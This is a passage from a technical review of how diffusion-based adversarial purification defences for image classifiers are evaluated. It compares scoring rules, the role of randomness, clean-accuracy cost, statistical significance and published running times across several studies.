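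Other results in *DiffBreak* suggest that this matters. With the same classifier, Kassis and colleagues ran a 20-step attack and purified only the finished image, 20 times. DiffPure's accuracy was 35.16%, about twice the 17.19% in the other test, even though the finished image was purified twice as many times as in one round of that test. The shorter attack may explain part of the difference.

Majority voting reduces the effect of luck but doesn't eliminate it. If each purification has a 30% chance of failing, six or more out of ten will fail about 5% of the time. Over 100 steps, this would almost certainly happen at least once.

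Du and colleagues object to counting the first random failure for this reason. They separate the attack from the scoring. The attacker saves the finished images, and the tester purifies them again with fresh noise. Applied to DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10 images, this gave the following accuracies:

| Attack | Scored with one purification | Scored with 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.00 | 93.33 |
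| DiffAttack | 55.49 | 61.57 |
| Full-gradient attack by Du and colleagues | 45.69 | 42.75 |

The DiffAttack paper had reported 46.88%. Du and colleagues take the higher figures as evidence that the scoring rule can exaggerate an attack's success, but they also reran the attack, so other differences may have contributed.

Averaging over 50 purifications raised accuracy under the weaker attack and lowered it under the stronger one, as in the worked example. A weak attack leaves many images with a failure probability below one half, and averaging makes these more likely to be classified correctly. A strong attack pushes more images above one half, where averaging makes failure more likely.

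The two groups' results are closer than their headline figures. Kassis and colleagues measured 39.45% with a vote over ten purifications and about 47.7% with a vote over 128. Du and colleagues' 42.75% lies between these. For a single purification of the finished image, the two groups' figures are 48.05% and 45.69%. The classifiers, attacks and test images differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but both groups found that DiffPure's accuracy is roughly 40% to 50% when chance failures during the attack do not count. The 17.19% figure applies to an attacker with very many tries.

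This agreement also casts doubt on the benefits of voting. Kassis and colleagues recommend voting because accuracy rose from 35.16% with one purification to 47.7% with 128 for DiffPure, and from 8.59% to 32.81% for GDMP. But they tested the single purification at every attack step too, so its score includes many chance failures that a vote over 128 filters out. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, which avoids this problem, averaging did not help against the strong attack. Voting does protect well against retries, but it requires running the purifier many times for every input.

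A tester can avoid choosing between scoring rules by saving the final adversarial images, running the purifier on each one at least as many times as the attacker could try, and publishing the number of failures per image. Readers can then calculate average, worst-of-N and majority-vote accuracy from the same counts. This adds little work. For an energy-based purifier, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per image to score saved images, compared with 13 minutes to run the attack again.

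The attack should still be optimised for the rule used to score the defence. An image optimised to defeat the purifier on average may not be the best one for an attacker who gets ten tries.

### Does the robustness come from the randomness?

An attacker normally has to finish the perturbation before the purifier draws its noise. Researchers disagree about how much of DiffPure's robustness comes from the attacker not knowing that noise and how much comes from removing the perturbation.

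Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested this by telling the attacker the random numbers in advance. They used two versions of DiffPure, one that adds random noise at the start and at every denoising step, and one that adds it only at the start. On CIFAR-10, the first version's accuracy was 47.27% under PGD with EOT, and 16.8% when the attacker knew all the random numbers. The second version's accuracy fell from 42.19% to 4.98%.

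Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew only the noise added at the start. The first version kept much of its robustness because the attacker still could not predict the later noise, while the second lost almost all of its robustness. Under the usual explanation, that the starting noise washes out the perturbation, the two versions should have done about equally well. They conclude that these purifiers mainly use randomness to avoid the most damaging attack directions and are poor at removing perturbations.

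Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, reached a similar result and divided robust accuracy into two parts:

accuracy with random noise = accuracy with known, fixed noise + remainder due to randomness

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 71.9% with random noise and 23.7% with fixed noise. On ImageNet, accuracy under BPDA was 63.7% with random noise and 29.5% with fixed noise. The random-noise figures come from attacks without EOT. With EOT, they were 59.3% on CIFAR-10 and 59.0% on ImageNet, which reduces the share due to randomness from about 48 to 36 points on CIFAR-10 and from about 34 to 30 points on ImageNet.

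Liu and Wei explain the accuracy that remains with fixed noise by compression. For a purifier g with fixed noise, they measure

compression rate = ‖g(x + η) − g(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where η is a small random change to the image x. At DiffPure's usual noise level the purifier shrank such changes to about a quarter of their length, so less of the perturbation reached the classifier. A version with a tenth of the noising steps shrank them only to 55%, and its accuracy with fixed noise was 0.1%. The purified images were not close to the originals, however. In one test, the ℓ2 distance from the original image was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it, because the purifier's own noise changed the image far more than the attack had.

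Liu and Wei attribute the remainder to gradient masking, meaning that randomness hides the gradient the attacker needs. As evidence, they report a correlation of only 0.17 between the perturbation from an EOT attack and the best one they could find for a particular draw of noise. They also note that EOT optimises against the average over many draws, whereas the test uses a single draw.

But part of the remainder would survive even a perfect attack. An attacker who does not know the noise must choose one perturbation δ for all draws, and for every image

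max over δ of E[failure(δ, noise)] ≤ E[max over δ of failure(δ, noise)]

The left side is the success rate of the best possible attacker who does not know the noise, and the right side is the success rate of the best possible attacker who does. Suppose a purifier has two equally likely draws, and each fails on a different perturbation that is harmless to the other. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, but one who doesn't can succeed only half the time, even with perfect gradients. The gap between 59.3% and 23.7% includes both this real protection and any weakness in the EOT attack, and the experiment cannot separate them.

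So the low figures apply if the attacker learns the seed from which the system computes its random numbers, as Liu and colleagues note, but not if the purifier draws its noise from a secure random number generator. Uncertainty about the noise also gives little protection against an attacker who can retry. With ten tries, the attacker in the two-draw example succeeds 99.9% of the time.

An older experiment seems to contradict both studies. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) fixed DiffPure's starting noise and found that it kept 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the random version. With three alternating noise patterns, there was no loss. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. But later attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy far below 88%, so the 2023 attack was probably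 too weak to settle the question.

Du and colleagues averaged over 50 purifications in their tests, which removes most of the randomness. EOT then attacks almost the same system that the tester scores, so Liu and Wei's objection to EOT hardly applies. DiffPure still kept 42.75% accuracy, and a purifier closer to the one Liu and Wei used kept 35.29%, both higher than the 23.7% for a single known draw. Averaging many different purifications may therefore add some robustness that does not depend on hiding the random draw from the attacker, though the studies differ in too many details to be sure.

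### A purifier without randomness

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, respond to the problem by building a deterministic purifier. Given an input, it searches nearby for an image that a diffusion-type model can reconstruct well after noise has been added. It scores each candidate x by

R(x) = average of ‖ξ + σ · s(x + σξ)‖²

where ξ is random noise, σ its strength and s the model's estimate of the direction towards more probable images. A perfect reconstruction would make R zero. The purifier takes 232 steps while σ falls from 50 to 0.01. At each step it first moves to a nearby point where R is worse and computes the gradient there, which steers the search towards regions where R stays low all around. Each estimate of R uses four noise samples from fixed seeds, and the attacker knows the seeds.

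Every scoring rule gives a deterministic purifier the same score, because every run gives the same answer. On CIFAR-10, Hoang and colleagues report 85.68% clean accuracy for one such purifier, and 69.08% robust accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They compare this with the 16.8% and 4.98% that Liu and colleagues measured for diffusion purifiers with known noise.

The comparison is unfair. Hoang and colleagues attacked their purifier only with BPDA, whereas Liu and colleagues used checkpointing to compute the gradient through the purifier. BPDA had also made DiffPure look far more robust than it was. Raising the number of BPDA steps from 20 to 200 lowered PurSAMERE's accuracy only to 67.9%, on a subset of 1,000 images, but adding steps does not correct a wrong gradient direction. Hoang and colleagues also trained their classifier on purified images, which may account for some of the improvement.

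The PurSAMERE paper justifies using BPDA by saying that the purifier's iterative search and limits on pixel values make it hard to differentiate. Du and colleagues differentiated a purifier with 1,500 steps, so a full-gradient attack on PurSAMERE looks feasible. Until someone tries one, the 69.08% shows only that the purifier resists an attack known to be weak.

### How large a difference has to be

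Even with an agreed rule, a test on a few hundred images gives an uncertain result. If the measured accuracy is p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, this gives:

| Images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 60 | 37.3% to 62.7% |
| 256 | 43.9% to 56.1% |
| 512 | 45.7% to 54.3% |

Purifying each image more times reduces the noise from the purifier but not the noise from the choice of images. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. Its accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% when scored with one purification per image, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% when scored with 50. The same kind of attack left only 41.76% accuracy on their full set of 510 images, about 15 points lower than the more consistent results on the small set.

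The difference between two measured accuracies is more uncertain than either of them. For independent samples, its margin of error is

1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The table applies this to several published gaps on CIFAR-10, all in percentage points.

| Comparison | Gap | Margin | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure by vote: Kassis and colleagues against Du and colleagues | 3.3 | 7.4 | No |
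| DiffPure by vote: exact against surrogate gradients | 4.3 | 8.5 | No |
| DiffPure by vote: 10 against 128 purifications | 8.3 | 8.6 | No |
| GDMP by vote: 10 against 128 purifications | 16.0 | 7.4 | Yes |
| DiffPure against GDMP under DiffHammer, worst-of-ten | 4.9 | 5.3 | No |
| DiffPure under AutoAttack: worst-of-ten against vote | 22.3 | 7.6 | Yes |
| DiffPure, all ten correct: DiffHammer against AutoAttack | 7.0 | 5.9 | Yes |
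| DiffPure over 50 purifications: DiffAttack against full gradient | 18.8 | 6.0 | Yes |

Most of these comparisons use the same images on both sides, which usually makes the true margin of error smaller. The margin then depends on how many images one attack breaks and the other does not. Kassis and colleagues say that the gap between exact and surrogate gradients, which is 11 of 256 images, proves the advantage of exact ones "unequivocally". If the two attacks disagreed on only those 11 images, the gap would be convincing, but if they disagreed on 61, split 36 to 25, it could easily be chance. Kassis and colleagues do not report how many images the attacks disagreed on.

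A gap of five images or fewer between two attacks on the same test set cannot be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, however much their results overlap. If the attacks are equally good, each image on which they disagree is like a coin toss, and five disagreements all fall on the same side with a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%. On 256 images, that rules out any claim based on a difference of less than about two percentage points.

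## How much accuracy on clean inputs does the robustness cost?

A purifier has no way to identify which details of an image an attacker added, so it also alters unattacked images, and the classifier then misclassifies some of them. Stronger purification usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so robust accuracy alone is a poor measure of how good a purifier is.

### Why purifiers lose real content

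Even a perfect diffusion model would lose some content, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*. Such a model receives a noisy image and returns a clean one, drawn at random from all the images that could have produced it. Let qₛ be the probability that the noisy image came from class s. The original belongs to class s with probability qₛ, and so does the returned image, so their classes agree with probability

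Σ qₛ²

Without noise, one class has probability 1, so the result always matches the true class. When only noise is left, agreement falls to 1/L for L equally common classes, or 10% for CIFAR-10. At noise levels in between, if a noisy image is 80% likely to show a cat and 20% likely to show a dog, agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) reports that adding noise to an ImageNet image and then removing it changes the image's class quite suddenly at an intermediate noise level, while some low-level features survive. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) puts the change at about 0.6 of the full diffusion time. DiffPure usually stops at 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The datasets and noise schedules differ, but DiffPure probably operates well below the noise level at which a typical image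 changes class. Its clean errors would then come mostly from images already close to the border between two classes.

Real purifiers also change images in ways a perfect one would not. Wang and colleagues found that filters and JPEG compression largely preserve the structure of clean images, whereas diffusion purifiers make stronger changes. On attacked images, purification mostly smoothed the perturbation and seldom restored the classifier's original response.

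### Original accuracy, clean accuracy and clean cost

The classifier's accuracy on unattacked images without a purifier is its original accuracy. The clean cost is what the purifier takes away:

clean cost = original accuracy − clean accuracy

The table gives examples for CIFAR-10, in percent and percentage points, from Du and colleagues and Li and colleagues.

| Defence | Original accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean cost |
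|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, one purification (Du and colleagues) | 95.1 | 89.0 | 6.1 |
| DiffPure, average of 50 purifications (Du and colleagues) | 95.1 | 93.3 | 1.8 |
| DiffPure (Li and colleagues) | 97.0 | 92.5 | 4.5 |
| ADBM (Li and colleagues) | 97.0 | 91.9 | 5.1 |
| Best adversarially trained classifier (Li and colleagues) | 97.0 | 93.3 | 3.8 |

The clean accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier should be compared with that of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) points out that papers on adversarial training rarely report this baseline, and calculates the loss in accuracy for 186 published models. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the average loss was 7.6 points against an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar architecture, and 12.0 points against the best ordinary classifier of any kind. For a purifier, the tester can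 measure the baseline simply by switching the purifier off. But if the developers retrained the classifier to suit the purifier, as Hoang and colleagues did for PurSAMERE, the fair baseline is the classifier they would otherwise have used.

Whether a clean cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. Carlini and colleagues note that any loss may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm. If a share p of inputs is attacked and all errors are equally harmful, a purifier reduces the total harm when

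p × (gain in robust accuracy) > (1 − p) × (clean cost)

In the tests by Li and colleagues, DiffPure raised robust accuracy from 0% to 42.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points. It would prevent more errors than it caused only if attackers altered more than about 10% of inputs. If an error on an attacked input did ten times as much harm as one on a clean input, DiffPure would reduce total harm once attackers altered more than about 1% of inputs.

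### What happens when a purifier cleans harder

Three sets of experiments on CIFAR-10 measure the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. All use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but the attacks and classifiers differ, so their trade-off curves are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Setting varied | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | 30 to 300 noising steps | PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples, gradients through all five denoising steps |
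| Li and colleagues | 100 to 150 noising steps | PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples, full gradient |
| Hoang and colleagues | How far the purifier may move the image | BPDA with 20 steps, using the identity as gradient |

(A hundred noising steps correspond to DiffPure's usual t* of 0.1.)

Lee and Kim found that clean accuracy fell over the whole range. Robust accuracy rose up to 200 steps and then fell too. It has to fall eventually, since it cannot exceed clean accuracy. Li and colleagues, who stopped at 150 steps, saw only the rising part:

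| Noising steps | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.4 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Robust accuracy | 42.2 | 43.8 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 49.0 |

ADBM, the version of DiffPure that Li and colleagues trained on attacks, has a robust accuracy of 47.7%. DiffPure reaches the same figure with 130 noising steps and no extra training, but its clean accuracy at that setting is 2.1 points lower than ADBM's. Comparing only robust accuracy would miss this benefit of ADBM's training.

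Purifying an image repeatedly has a similar effect to adding more noise. In an ImageNet test by Lee and Kim with a budget of 4/255, a second round of purification raised robust accuracy from 19.8% to 25.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 64.8% to 59.1%.

The denoising method also affects accuracy. Li and colleagues kept the noise at 100 steps and compared two samplers, the procedures that remove it. A deterministic sampler did about as well with one denoising step (91.8% clean, 41.4% robust) as with 100 (93.5% and 41.2%). With a random sampler, which adds fresh noise as it denoises, cutting the steps from 100 to five reduced both clean accuracy (from 90.5% to 68.8%) and robust accuracy (from 45.8% to 31.3%).

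At 100 denoising steps, the random sampler's robust accuracy is 4.6 points higher than the deterministic sampler's, but this may only be because it cleans the inputs more heavily. In the table above, the deterministic sampler reaches nearly the same clean and robust accuracy between 120 and 130 noising steps.

Hoang and colleagues tried three limits on how far PurSAMERE may move an image in ℓ2 distance. They tested each limit against BPDA and against a grey-box attack that runs 20 steps of PGD on the classifier alone.

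| Distance limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under grey-box PGD | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

Raising the limit from 2 to 2.5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raises accuracy under BPDA by 15.2 points. The next increase lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount but adds only 5.7 points under BPDA. Under the grey-box attack, the ranking of the limits is reversed, because even the smallest limit removes most of the perturbations and the extra cleaning only does damage. A developer who used that test alone would pick the setting that does worst under BPDA. Since BPDA is a weak attack, a full-gradient attack might change the ranking again.

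### What voting does to clean accuracy

Combining several purifications recovers some of the lost clean accuracy. In the cat and dog example, a single draw is right 68% of the time. A vote over many draws from the same noisy image would always settle on the cat, which is right 80% of the time. Real purifiers add fresh noise on every run, so a vote also combines several noisy views of the same picture.

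In Du and colleagues' tests, averaging over 50 purifications reduced DiffPure's loss of clean accuracy from 6.1 to 1.8 points and raised the clean accuracy of an energy-based purifier from 72.16% to 85.69%. The gain can be larger with more noise. Lee and Kim gained 8.17 points of clean accuracy by combining 40 purifications at 200 noising steps, with little change in robust accuracy.

Clean and robust accuracy must be measured with the same readout. A table that paired DiffPure's clean accuracy over 50 purifications (93.33%) with its robust accuracy for a single purification (45.69%) would combine results from two different systems.

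### Comparing defences at matched clean cost

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* uses a method that stops a defence from winning merely by cleaning harder:

1. Measure the clean cost of the purifier under test, with the readout it would use in practice.

2. Run each rival at many settings on unattacked images.

3. Discard the settings that cost more clean accuracy than the purifier under test. Of those left, keep the one with the highest clean cost.

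4. Attack the purifier and the chosen rivals equally strongly, and compare robust accuracy.

The third step assumes that losing more clean accuracy brings more robustness. Lee and Kim's robustness peak at 200 noising steps shows that this isn't always true, so it is safer to choose the permitted setting that performs best under attack on a separate set of images.

Suppose that PurSAMERE is the purifier under test, and that an invented rival protects the same classifier and faces an equally strong attack. The rival has four settings:

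| Rival's setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92.0 | 40.0 |
| B | 89.0 | 55.0 |
| C | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| D | 82.0 | 71.0 |

Ranked by best robust accuracy, the rival wins by 71.0% to 69.08%. Matching reverses the result:

| PurSAMERE's distance limit | Permitted settings | Matched setting | PurSAMERE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | A | 8.2 |
| 2.5 | A, B | B | 8.4 |
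| 3 | A, B, C | C | 5.1 |

Setting D never qualifies because its clean accuracy is lower than every PurSAMERE setting's. This comparison does not require the original accuracy, since both defences use the same classifier.

The method favours the purifier under test if the rival has only a few settings. With the roles reversed, B would be compared with PurSAMERE at a limit of 2 and would score higher, 55.0% to 48.17%, even though its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower. A tester should therefore try closely spaced settings and report the remaining difference in clean accuracy between the matched pair.

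Published figures allow one such comparison, between ADBM and DiffPure. ADBM has 91.9% clean accuracy, and of the DiffPure settings in the sweep by Li and colleagues, only the one with 100 noising steps does at least as well. ADBM's robust accuracy is 5.5 points higher than that setting's, so its advantage did not come from giving up clean accuracy.

PurSAMERE's headline comparison is between defences with different clean accuracy. Hoang and colleagues report 69.08% robust accuracy for PurSAMERE and 39.16% for the best rival, but the rival has 88.77% clean accuracy and PurSAMERE has 85.68%. PurSAMERE's middle setting is closer to the rival in clean accuracy, and it reduces the lead in robust accuracy from 29.9 to 24.2 points. Neither lead is adjusted for the weaker attack PurSAMERE faced.

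Matching purifiers on clean accuracy also tests whether a complicated one does better than a simple one. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate noise level for each image, so that cleaner images receive less noise, and reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy. In the web-page tests of *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, this sample-specific purifier had 90.5% clean accuracy and kept 56.7% under a grey-box attack, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. The perturbations were larger than those the sample-specific method was designed for, so this result does not refute the reported gains, but it shows why evaluations should include a fixed noise level as a baseline.

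### Leaving out the images that were already wrong

Some testers attack only images that the system labelled correctly beforehand. If they select images using the defended system, every defence starts at 100% and the clean cost disappears. Robust accuracy then becomes approximately

robust accuracy on all images / clean accuracy

For PurSAMERE's three settings, this gives 52.8%, 71.6% and 80.6%. Counting only images that the defended system got right also exaggerates the benefit of stronger purification. In the sweep by Li and colleagues, going from 100 to 150 noising steps gains 6.9 points, but it would have gained 10.1 with that selection.

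Du and colleagues reprint an earlier result that lists 100% clean accuracy for a purifier. In their own test, the same purifier reached 85.69% with a single purification. They do not explain the 100%, but this kind of selection would produce it.

Testing only the images that the undefended classifier gets right hides less, because the score still includes the purifier's damage to those images, though it excludes the classifier's own errors. In the second round of web-page tests, the undefended agent was right on 273 of 300 pages, and with one diffusion purifier it was still right on 83.2% of those under attack. That is about 227 pages, or 75.7% of all 300, plus any of the other 27 that the purifier corrects. To allow such conversions, a tester can publish the total number of images and how many were correct without the defence, with it, and under attack.

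### Choosing settings on separate images

Developers can choose a diffusion purifier's settings by attacking a separate set of images, as long as they no longer count those attacks as unseen. Lee and Kim therefore go too far when they argue that developers generally cannot validate the settings properly because the model's training involves no adversarial examples.

Lee and Kim instead searched for good settings on the same 512 images they used in their final tests. This favours whichever setting best suits those images. If ten settings all had a true robust accuracy of 50% and we measured each on a different random sample of 512 images, the best would score about 53.4% on average. The bias is smaller when all settings share the same images, because difficult images lower every setting's score. Lee and Kim's purifier beat DiffPure by 9.0 points, so selection probably explains only a small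 part of its lead.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* describes a better procedure, which chooses settings on one set of inputs and repeats the main comparisons on another. One purifier lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points on the first 200 pages, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 6.5, and by 1.0 point on the second set. With so few inputs, two defences that appear to lose the same amount of clean accuracy may differ by several points. Measuring clean accuracy requires no attack, so testers can usually use far more images. At 92% clean accuracy, the margin of error is about 2.3 points on 512 images and 0.5 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000.

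## How should the running time of a purifier be measured and compared?

A purifier processes every input, attacked or not, so it slows ordinary use too. Published times for DiffPure on ImageNet differ by a factor of about 20, and claimed speed-ups over it range from 2.5-fold to more than a thousandfold. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the testers timed and which baseline they chose.

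### Latency, throughput and function evaluations

Latency is the wait for one answer, and throughput is the number of inputs that the system finishes per second. They differ because a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many inputs at once. If a batch of B inputs takes T seconds, the throughput is B/T, but every input waits the full T seconds. A car's camera needs low latency, whereas a service that screens uploaded photographs overnight needs only high throughput.

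Neither figure carries over to another machine, so researchers also count function evaluations, which are passes through the purifier's neural network. For most diffusion purifiers,

latency ≈ fixed cost + K · R · S · e · τ

if the purifications run one after another. K is the number of purifications in a vote, R the number of rounds of adding and removing noise in each purification, S the number of denoising steps per round, e the number of function evaluations per step and τ the time for one evaluation. Simple solvers have e = 1. Heun's method, a more accurate solver, has e = 2. The fixed cost includes the classifier.

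Counts of function evaluations are comparable only between purifiers with similar networks. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) describes a purifier, OSCP, that needs a single function evaluation. That count excludes three other networks that run on every image: an encoder that compresses it, a decoder that restores it, and a network that processes a map of its edges.

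A published time needs the following details:

- the GPU model and how many GPUs the testers used
- the batch size, which should be one for latency
- the resolution of the images, or the length of the recording
- the numerical precision, since 16-bit arithmetic is often faster than 32-bit but can change the output
- the sampler and the number of steps
- the number of votes

Accuracy and running time must be measured with the same settings. For example, an accuracy averaged over 50 purifications needs 50 times the computation of a single purification. The timing program must also wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock, because GPUs accept new work before completing earlier work.

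Dividing the running time by the classifier's own, as Croce and colleagues did for their slow-down factors, removes some of the differences between machines. However, it also makes the same purifier look faster when the classifier is slower.

### Published times for DiffPure

DiffPure is the usual baseline, so several groups have timed it. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, compared it with a purifier that takes fewer steps. Huang and colleagues compared it with DBLP, and *AMRM-Pure* compared it with RAMRM-Pure. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, adapted it to video. The table gives times in seconds.

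| Purifier under test | Input | GPU | DiffPure | Purifier under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | ImageNet | H100 | 4.13 | 1.08 |
| OSCP | ImageNet | F40 | 11 | 0.1 |
| DBLP | ImageNet | not stated | 53 | 0.2 |
| RAMRM-Pure | ImageNet | A40, batch of 32 | 81.54 | 62.52 |
| RAMRM-Pure | CIFAR-10 | A40, batch of 32 | 12.39 | 29.73 |
| FMVP | Video | RTX 4090 | 35.91 or 3.62 | 1.44 |

The four ImageNet times for DiffPure range from 4.13 to 81.54 seconds. The highest comes from *AMRM-Pure*, but it is unclear whether that paper's times are for one image or a whole batch. If they are for a batch, DiffPure took about 2.5 seconds per image, which would be the lowest of the four.

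Different hardware cannot explain all of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues also timed OSCP and measured 0.8 seconds, eight times as long as Lei and colleagues had reported, but their time for DiffPure was only about five times Lei and colleagues' figure. A slower GPU alone should have slowed both purifiers by roughly the same factor, so the settings probably differed too. Whether DBLP is faster than OSCP depends on which OSCP time is used. DBLP takes a quarter of the time that Huang and colleagues measured for OSCP, but twice the time that Lei and colleagues reported.

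*AMRM-Pure* also shows why speed and accuracy must come from the same version of a purifier. The version in the table had 62.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and took 2.4 times as long as DiffPure. A version built on a smaller model took 11.77 seconds, slightly less than DiffPure, but its robust accuracy was 45.2%. Quoting the second version's speed with the first version's accuracy would overstate how well either performs.

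### How a slow baseline inflates a speed-up

Nguyen and colleagues claim a 47-fold speed-up for NADD. Their baseline is Lee and Kim's purifier, which took 46.98 seconds to add and remove noise eight times. Dividing by NADD's 1.08 seconds gives 43.5, so they seem to have rounded NADD's time down to one second. NADD is 15 times as fast as a single round of Lee and Kim's purifier, which took 15.88 seconds, and 3.8 times as fast as DiffPure.

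DiffPure took 100 steps in this test, at 41 milliseconds per step. Lee and Kim's purifier uses the same type of diffusion model but took 76 milliseconds per step, which suggests that its code or settings were less efficient. At DiffPure's rate, the 620 steps of Lee and Kim's purifier would have taken about 26 seconds, and NADD's speed-up would have been about 24-fold.

It can still be reasonable to use the slower baseline, because Lee and Kim's purifier was the most robust of the earlier diffusion purifiers in the comparison, and a user may want to know how long it takes to get that much protection. But then the comparison should be made at equal accuracy and include faster settings of the baseline.

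In the video tests, FMVP's speed advantage over DiffPure depends mostly on which sampler DiffPure uses. Tang and colleagues ran DiffPure with the original random sampler, DDPM, which took 35.91 seconds per video, and with the faster deterministic sampler, DDIM, which took 3.62 seconds. FMVP took 1.44 seconds with ten steps, so it was 25 times as fast as DiffPure with DDPM and 2.5 times as fast as DiffPure with DDIM. DDIM is the fairer baseline because the slower sampler gave no clear benefit. Averaged over two video datasets, DiffPure's robust accuracy under the adaptive attack DiffHammer was 8.5% with DDPM and 12.0% with DDIM.

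The speed-up of one purifier over another depends on the settings, even when both run on the same GPU. Lei and colleagues timed DiffPure and OSCP at three resolutions. OSCP always takes one step, but DiffPure takes more steps as the noise level t* rises.

| Image size | DiffPure at t* = 0.1 | OSCP | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 10 s | 0.05 s | 200 |
| 512 × 512 | 27 s | 0.1 s | 270 |
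| 1024 × 1024 | 145 s | 0.5 s | 290 |

OSCP was 40 times as fast as DiffPure on small images with t* = 0.02, and 1,440 times as fast on large images with t* = 0.5. However, few people would run DiffPure with t* = 0.5, because that much noise would destroy much of the images' content.

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Li and colleagues, DiffPure with a deterministic sampler did almost as well with one denoising step as with 100. One step takes about a hundredth of the network computation, so changing the sampler could give much of a hundredfold speed-up over DiffPure's default. Anyone who proposes a fast purifier should compare it with this one-step version and check whether the result also holds on ImageNet.

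### Fewer steps

Taking fewer steps is the simplest way to save time, but each step then has to remove more noise, and errors grow. NADD takes 29 steps. It uses a newer type of diffusion model that works well with few steps, and adds much more noise than DiffPure does. To keep the content, it chooses a random target x̄ a short distance from the input and pulls the image towards it while denoising:

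step direction = (1 − w) · denoising direction + w · direction towards x̄

The weight w decreases during denoising, and the pull stops before the end. Without this early stop, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier restored the attack along with the content.

Nguyen and colleagues attacked NADD on 512 CIFAR-10 images with 200 PGD steps, 20 EOT samples and gradients through the whole purifier. NADD's robust accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 55.8% for Lee and Kim's purifier. This gap is smaller than the six-point margin of error for two independent samples of that size, so the evidence favours calling NADD about as robust and much faster, rather than more robust. An attack on NADD must also account for the input's influence through the target x̄, the kind of path that earlier attacks on the guided purifier GDMP missed.

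The ImageNet evidence is weaker because NADD's record of 44.2% robust accuracy comes from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, NADD was 11.6 points more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. Latency also excludes the large amount of compute used to train the ImageNet version, whose diffusion model Nguyen and colleagues trained on 64 H100 GPUs.

FMVP saves steps by learning a straighter route. It replaces a random part of the video with noise, and a network learns the velocity that leads in a straight line from this damaged video x₀ to the clean video x₁. Purification then repeats

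xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + v(xₖ, tₖ) · Δt

where v is the network's estimate of x₁ − x₀. If the path were perfectly straight, one step would be enough. Tang and colleagues found that 10 or 12 steps usually worked best, and that 20 steps doubled the time. Under DiffHammer, FMVP's best version had 32.0% robust accuracy, well above DiffPure's 8.5% and 12.0%. A PGD attack with full gradients averaged over many runs would be a useful second test.

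### One-step distillation

OSCP and DBLP train a new network to do in one step what a diffusion model does in many. Both start from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and turn it into a consistency model. Such a model f must give the same answer at every point on a denoising path:

f(zₜ, t) = f(zₛ, s) for any two noise levels t and s on the path

All points on the path then lead to the same clean image, so the purifier can produce that image directly. During training, the original diffusion model takes a short step along the path, and the new network learns to give the same output before and after the step. OSCP's training, like DBLP's, also includes adversarial perturbations.

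Working on a compressed version of the image saves more time. Both purifiers use a map of the edges in the input as a guide for recovering lost detail.

Lei and colleagues report 74.2% robust accuracy for OSCP on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The attack probably targeted only the classifier, because they list 73.0% for DiffPure under the same attack, while Nguyen and colleagues list 38.7% for DiffPure under AutoAttack with the same perturbation budget. For an adaptive test, Lei and colleagues used ten steps of Diff-PGD, a diffusion-based attack that Huang and colleagues also used on DBLP. OSCP kept 59.0% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for DiffPure and 63.0% for DBLP.

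Ten attack steps are few, as Räber and colleagues showed with longer attacks on image compression. Lei and colleagues also left out EOT because their network is deterministic, but OSCP adds random noise to the image before the network runs. Skipping EOT is reasonable only if the attacker and the defence use the same noise, and a deployed system could draw fresh noise for every input.

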